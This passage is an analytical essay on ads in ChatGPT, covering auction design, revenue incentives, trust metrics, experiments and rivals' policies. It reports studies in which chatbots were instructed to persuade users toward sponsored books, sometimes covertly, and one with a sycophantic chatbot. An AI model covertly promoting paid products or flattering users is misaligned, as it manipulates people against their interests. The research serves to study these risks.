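*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes a cautious version. The model first writes its answer without ads, and a separate step then inserts labeled ads at suitable points. Advertisers bid on "genres", which are broad groups of related content such as outdoor equipment, rather than on a user's exact words. This protects privacy, and it saves time because the system does not have to run a new auction for every sentence.

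The objective is to maximize social welfare, which here means the total value that the chosen placements create. The auction is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays for the value that its presence takes away from the other bidders. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the answer about camping has room for two ads, and three advertisers value the places as follows:

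| Advertiser | Place after the packing advice | Place after the food advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tent shop | 10 cents | 4 cents |
| Stove maker | 8 cents | 7 cents |
| Travel insurer | 3 cents | 2 cents |

The best combination puts the tent shop after the packing advice and the stove maker after the food advice, for a total value of 17 cents. Without the tent shop, the other two advertisers could have created 10 cents of value. With it, they create only the stove maker's 7 cents, so the tent shop pays the 3-cent difference. The stove maker likewise pays 2 cents, because without it the others would have created 12 cents instead of 10.

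In a VCG auction, an advertiser's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays for a given place, so the advertiser has no reason to misstate what the place is worth to it. With only one place and no relevance scores, the VCG auction becomes an ordinary second-price auction, the simplest auction related to the one OpenAI uses.

The 17 cents in this example leaves out the ads' effect on the person reading the answer. If each ad annoyed or distracted the reader by an amount worth 8 cents, the system should drop the stove ad, which is worth only 7 cents to its advertiser, and keep the tent ad. A platform that ignores this annoyance and distraction will show too many ads even if its auction works perfectly. OpenAI says its system is meant to maximize "both advertiser and user value", but it doesn't publish how it weighs the two.

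Measuring how much an ad harms the reader is the hard part. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* uses a language model to judge how well an ad fits the text around it, but an ad that fits well can still do harm. For example, a tent ad can fit advice about wet tents perfectly and still persuade someone to buy a tent they don't need.

Tang and colleagues measured quality more directly in *Ads That Talk Back* (2025). They built a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its answers and tested it with 179 people. Their benchmarks showed only a slight loss of performance, but participants struggled to notice the ads. The small loss offers limited reassurance, because general benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct and well written, and such answers can still steer readers to a more expensive product.

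*LLMAdBench* (2026) separates these qualities by asking people to compare two versions of an answer that contains an ad. They choose the version that:

- reads more smoothly
- has the more visible ad
- better preserves the usefulness of the rest of the answer
- has the ad they would be more likely to click
- feels more trustworthy and less manipulative
- they prefer overall

An ad that blends smoothly into an answer may be harder to recognize as an ad. A company that optimized only for smooth reading and clicks could therefore end up hiding its ads unintentionally.

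OpenAI puts ads in a separate box, which avoids this problem and makes it possible to test whether ads influence answers, because anyone can see where the answer ends and the ad begins. If ads inside answers would attract more clicks, OpenAI gives up some revenue by keeping them separate.

### The incentive to favor commercial conversations

Even if OpenAI keeps ads out of the answering model's input and ad results out of its training, people still decide what ChatGPT should be good at. They choose which features to build, which follow-up questions it suggests and which subjects are too sensitive for ads. Once ads bring in money, some of these choices lead to more revenue than others.

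In a hypothetical case, OpenAI tests a version of ChatGPT that offers to compare products slightly more often. The change turns 2% of 500 million daily chats into shopping chats, and half of those 10 million chats show one additional ad. At $25 per thousand impressions, the additional ads earn $125,000 a day, or about $46 million a year. No advertiser asked for the change, and many users might find the comparisons helpful. But a team that made ChatGPT offer more help with poetry could not show its managers a similar gain in revenue.

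CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, describes advertisers as a second customer, the one "with the real money". It argues that a developer in this position starts optimizing its users for advertisers instead of optimizing its product for users. Ads make up only about 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, so advertisers don't yet provide most of its money. But they are the only ones paying for most conversations on the free plan, so the description fits that plan better.

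Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned on February 9, the day the ads began. She had spent two years working on safety policies and on how OpenAI built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

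Hitzig did not think ads were wrong in themselves, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles but worried that later ones would not, because a growing ad business would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. She recalled that Facebook had once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and that those promises had eroded.

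She thought the danger was greater at OpenAI because of what people tell ChatGPT. Users had confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, creating what she called an "archive of human candor", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Advertising built on that archive could manipulate people even with blind answering, because an ad that exploits someone's fears can do harm even when it is displayed separately from the answer.

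Her argument is a prediction, so it isn't refuted by ads still appearing below the answers ten months later. The new formats since then, such as Sponsored Agents, give it some support. But OpenAI labels these as advertising and had announced in January that it wanted ads people could talk to, and adding them does not in itself break its promise about answers.

### OpenAI's case that trust matters more

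Before Hitzig resigned, OpenAI had promised to put trust ahead of revenue. It had also said in January that its subscription and enterprise businesses were "already strong" and that its long-term focus was on products people value enough to pay for. In August, it called protecting trust its "North Star".

Awan has said that OpenAI judges proposed changes by a ranked list of priorities, with trust above revenue. Stellar Moments, a website that summarized his interview, gives the example of an ad so well matched that the user wonders whether the microphone is on. Awan would reject the ad because it damages trust, even though it might be useful. He also argued that having several sources of revenue helps keep ads separate from answers, because OpenAI does not depend on advertisers alone.

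That argument is strong at present. Before the 2026 holidays, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $2 billion from ads and $48 billion from everything else. If a biased version of ChatGPT raised ad revenue by 10%, or $200 million, but drove away customers worth 0.5% of the other revenue, or $240 million, OpenAI's annualized revenue would fall by $40 million.

The same calculation gives a different result if OpenAI meets its 2030 forecasts of $100 billion from ads and $184 billion from other sources. A 10% rise in ad revenue would then be worth $10 billion, while losing 0.5% of the rest would cost about $0.9 billion. Distrust would also drive away free users and reduce ad revenue, making the bias less profitable than this. But users would leave over the bias only if they noticed it. The financial protection Awan described would therefore weaken if the ad business grows as OpenAI plans.

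Ads could also give OpenAI a reason to offer free users a better model, if better answers make the ads more valuable. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper on advertising and subscriptions, suggests testing whether better service raises ad revenue per interaction when the number of ads, the user's purpose and advertiser conditions are comparable. It also proposes separating the sources of ad growth, because growth from showing more ads would be weak evidence that OpenAI profits from better answers.

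Even a positive result would apply mainly to conversations that attract ads. Advertising could give OpenAI a good reason to improve ChatGPT's advice on tents, but not its help with a poem or a question about depression, where OpenAI earns nothing from ads. OpenAI could show that trust comes first by publishing cases in which it rejected a change that would have raised ad revenue, with the test results that led to the decision.

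## What the ads do to users' trust

Even if ads never change ChatGPT's answers, users may suspect that they do. Some suspected this before the test began. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* described "rampant speculation" among users who believed they had seen paid placements in ChatGPT's replies.

When OpenAI announced the $100 million run rate on March 26, it also reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and "low dismissal rates of ads". It did not name the metrics, publish their values or say how large a change would have counted as an impact. According to Babu, analysts warned that ads could irritate some customers and hurt trust in ChatGPT.

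### Four things "trust" can mean

OpenAI's claim could refer to any of these:

- Trust in an answer: the user believes what ChatGPT tells them.
- Trust in the company: the user believes that OpenAI keeps its promises, for example about private chats.
- Tolerance of ads: the user puts up with them.
- Continued use: the user keeps coming back.

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT which dishwasher to buy and sees an ad for one brand below the answer. She ignores the ad, but the answer also praises that brand. She wonders whether the manufacturer paid for the praise, so she checks a review site before buying. She now trusts ChatGPT's answers less, even though she hasn't dismissed any ads and uses ChatGPT as often as before.

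A user may close every ad immediately but still follow ChatGPT's advice without hesitation. A programmer may distrust OpenAI but rely on ChatGPT's code, because he can run it and see whether it works.

### What dismissal rates measure

The dismissal rate is a weak measure of how well users tolerate ads, because ignoring an ad takes less effort than closing it. Americans click on fewer than 1% of ChatGPT ads. If they also dismiss about 1%, about 98% get no reaction, and the dismissal rate doesn't show what users thought of those ads.

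In June, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said that the share of users closing ads had fallen by 50% since February, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions*. Without a starting rate, we can't tell whether the share fell from 10% to 5% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. eMarketer took the drop as a sign that the ads had become more relevant. That is plausible, but the rate can also fall because the people who dislike ads most stop seeing them.

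In an invented example, 1,000 users each see the same number of ads. Fifty of them hate ads and dismiss 20% of those they see, while the other 950 dismiss 1%. The overall dismissal rate is 1.95%. If the 50 then turn off ads or upgrade to Plus, the rate falls by almost half, to 1%, even though nobody likes the ads any better.

Search Engine Roundtable reported that OpenAI replaced the "Sponsored" label at the top left of the ad box with the word "Ad" on the right-hand side. If people notice the new label less, they may dismiss fewer ads because they don't recognize them as ads.

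### What a six-week test could detect

Detecting a small change in trust takes a large sample. As in the last section's test of recommendations, if 80% of users say they trust ChatGPT's answers, reliably detecting a five-point change takes about 1,100 people per group, and a one-point change takes about 26,000.

Effects on trust are often small. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Some saw a banner warning them about this. The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, or about a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale if answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting an effect of that size reliably takes about 1,300 people per group. As the title indicates, the warnings did not reduce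 the chatbot's influence, so people can trust a chatbot slightly less and still be swayed by it.

OpenAI has enough users for very large samples, but in March few of them were seeing ads. If ads lowered trust by five points among people who saw them, and a fifth of the people in the survey had seen any, the average would fall by one point. To detect that drop, OpenAI would need 26,000 people in each group, instead of the 1,100 needed to detect a five-point drop.

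More users presumably saw an ad at some point in the six weeks than on a given day, but Sensor Tower estimated that ads had reached only about 5% of mobile users by mid-March. At 5%, the average would fall by a quarter of a point, and the survey would need about 400,000 people per group to detect the drop. Advertisers had a similar problem. One agency executive said that ads appeared too rarely for them to understand the ads' impact, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT ads will soon reach more users*.

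OpenAI could avoid this dilution by withholding ads from some users at random and comparing only people whose chats would have attracted an ad. It did not mention such a comparison in March. The comparison would still miss any loss of trust that news of the ads caused equally in both groups, because people who never see an ad can read that ChatGPT has them and begin to doubt its answers.

Simply comparing trust before and after the launch also doesn't separate the effect of the ads from the effects of other events. During the same weeks, OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon that Anthropic had declined, and both companies drew attention with Super Bowl advertising. Digiday's *Why OpenAI's ad business is still a work in progress* linked these events to the early hostility towards the ads. The deal could have lowered trust, or something else could have raised it and hidden harm from the ads.

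Six weeks is also too short to observe a slow change. If ads reduced the share of users who trust the answers by half a percentage point a month, the loss would be 0.75 points after six weeks and 12 points after two years. Because the rollout was gradual, many people had seen ads for much less than six weeks.

Users who leave ChatGPT drop out of OpenAI's trust metric. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users trust ChatGPT, and ads cause 40 of them to stop trusting it. Trust falls from 80% to 76%, with 760 users who trust it and 240 who don't. If 50 of those 240 then leave for a rival, 760 of the remaining 950 trust ChatGPT, which is 80% again. The metric would show no impact, even though 40 people stopped trusting ChatGPT and 50 left. To catch this, OpenAI would have to keep surveying the original 1,000 people, including those who left.

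### Experiments with ads in chatbots

Experiments can separate the effect of ads from everything else that happened in 2026. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,012 people who often read e-books. Each person chose a real Kindle book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

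After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books had been sponsored and let them decide again.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
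| Chatbot, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chatbot, told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot, told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero, which is the main reason scores were low. When the chatbot tried to persuade participants without a label, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did usually picked out the right books.

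None of the five versions matches ChatGPT, where the ads are labeled and separate and the answering model is not supposed to promote them. The chatbot that listed sponsored books first is similar because it also didn't try to persuade users. Its sales rate for sponsored books was only 4.4 percentage points higher than the search page's, a difference that chance could explain. The large effect came from the model's own words, as in the sponsored-flight experiments.

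Labels gave little protection when the model's replies were meant to persuade. They lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. This drop was not statistically significant, but the results are consistent with one as large as 12 points.

The last column is the experiment's closest measure of trust. About 35% of participants had kept their book, so a five-point fall means roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels and a warning from the start. But most people who had kept a book still wanted it, so learning about the promotion had a limited effect.

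Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked about trust more directly in *GenAI Advertising*, an earlier version of the paper on the 179-person experiment mentioned in the last section. Participants used a chatbot running on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads written into its answers. The researchers said they were studying the chatbot's personality, so participants had no reason to look for ads.

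People rated answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the chatbot labeled its ads, people found it less trustworthy and more intrusive. About half of the people in the labeled groups did not notice the "Sponsored" link. A company that labels its ads can therefore lose trust it would have kept by hiding them, at least until users find out.

Each of the six groups had only 28 to 31 people. Even after combining the two models, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is over four times the effect of the warning banner on trust in performance. The study's chatbot put an ad in every answer that was even remotely relevant to the product, far more often than ChatGPT did in its first weeks of showing ads.

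The study also suggests that dismissal rates may be a poor measure of annoyance. More participants asked the chatbot to stop showing ads than clicked the label to see its explanation. If ChatGPT users do the same, OpenAI would have to look for complaints in their messages, because dismissal counts would not include them.

### What people say about the ads

On January 27 and 28, two weeks before the launch, the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,085 US adults about ads in AI search results. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* reported that 63% agreed that ads would make them trust the results less (27% strongly and 36% somewhat), while 24% disagreed. Respondents were predicting their reaction to ads they had not yet seen, since the survey dates given in eMarketer's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI* fall before the launch.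 Just over half of US adults had tried an AI search tool.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* reports a similar result from an older survey about ads inside answers. In April 2025, 31 of 48 people called such ads unacceptable and two called them acceptable. More than a third of the comments mentioned trust or objectivity. The sample was tiny, and the question was about a more intrusive design than the one OpenAI chose.

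Regular users seem more relaxed. The research company Zappi surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI assistants, more than half of them daily. It concluded in *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* that these users do not automatically resist ads, but that their trust becomes fragile when ads interfere with recommendations, personalization or sensitive conversations. On this evidence, users may accept a box below the answer as long as they believe it stays separate.

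Public comments about the ads also became friendlier. Digiday reported that Pulsar, which analyzes online discussion, scored sentiment at −17.9% at the launch and 49.3% by mid-April. But by then some of the most positive comments came from marketers and businesspeople, who may have liked the ads because they wanted to buy them. Their comments are not evidence that users trust ChatGPT's answers.

In both the surveys and the experiments, people objected to promotion in a chatbot when they thought about it. Ipsos prompted them to think about it by asking about ads, and Salvi and colleagues did so by revealing which books were sponsored. While using the chatbot, most participants in the experiments noticed little. This difference could explain why 63% of adults expected to lose trust while OpenAI measured no loss, although the small number of ads in March is an equally good explanation. It also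 suggests that credible news of an advertiser influencing an answer could damage trust more than months of labeled ads.

### Use and subscriptions since the launch

OpenAI said at the Cannes advertising festival in June that ads had not measurably changed how people use ChatGPT, according to the marketing agency Noble Studios. But Digiday cited estimates from Apptopia, which tracks app usage, that the average daily user's time in ChatGPT fell 18.3%, from 25.2 minutes a day on March 2 to 20.6 minutes on May 11. Digiday noted that the data do not show a direct link to ads.

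Ads were probably not the main cause of the fall in time spent. If a fifth of users saw ads each day and everyone else kept the same habits, that fifth would have had to cut their time by more than 90% to produce such a fall. Time spent also fell by 14.5% among the most active tenth of users, who are probably more likely to pay for a plan without ads. Other possible causes include the approaching summer holidays and new users who open the app only briefly.

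OpenAI's claim and Apptopia's figures can both be right, because use could have fallen equally among people with and without ads. In that case, ads made no difference to the decline. Comparing the United States with a country that did not yet have ads, such as Germany, would help test this. A similar fall there would point to another cause.

ChatGPT's total audience kept growing. The Media Leader put it at more than 900 million users when ads were running in seven countries, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion people a week in October. So if some users left because of ads, more people joined. But many of the new users may live in countries where ads had just started, and their growth could hide losses among Americans who had seen ads for months.

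OpenAI has not published the most useful figures: how many free users turn off ads, how many Go subscribers cancel, and how many people upgrade to Plus because of ads. Even these would be hard to interpret. Someone who upgrades to avoid ads dislikes the ads but must still value the answers enough to pay for them. A Go subscriber who cancels might be switching to Claude or returning to the free plan to turn off ads there.

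People have also seen many more ads since OpenAI made its claim about trust. In June, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reported ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses. Adthena's February test had found ads in 0.8%. The two studies used different prompts, so the increase is uncertain. At 13%, someone who asks ten questions has about a 75% chance of seeing at least one ad, compared with 8% at the February rate. OpenAI's March result is weak evidence of how people react to that many ads.

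### What rivals' choices suggest

Competitors have their own data on how users react, so their decisions offer some evidence of what they expect. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the companies' official positions as of May 2026:

| Service | Official position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude | No ads beside chats, no influence from advertisers and no unrequested product placements |
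| Perplexity | Users can buy products, but advertisers can't pay to appear in the related products |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a short introduction connecting them to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above and below the overview, and inside it in some countries |

Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing ads in 2024 and abandoned them in February 2026, according to *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?* on the anonymous site chatgptads-info.pages.dev. The blog muskan-blog.pages.dev reports that Perplexity thought ads put too much of users' trust at risk. Both sources are weak, though Perplexity's official position in May fits their account. Perplexity may also have had other reasons. It is much smaller than ChatGPT, so it probably had less ad revenue to lose, and a company giving up a disappointing product has an incentive to say it did so for its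 users.

Anthropic built a marketing campaign on its refusal to run ads in Claude. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes its Super Bowl ads, which had titles such as "Betrayal" and "Deception" and the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". Anthropic evidently expected many people to dislike ads in chatbots. But it has fewer free users to support, so it gives up much less by refusing ads than OpenAI would.

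Microsoft and Google, which both had years of experience with search ads, made the opposite choice. Google has kept ads out of its Gemini app but put them in AI Overviews and AI Mode, so it does not seem to think users would reject ads beside AI answers. Digiday's *As ChatGPT's growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* noted that people who leave ChatGPT for Gemini to avoid ads may only be delaying them.
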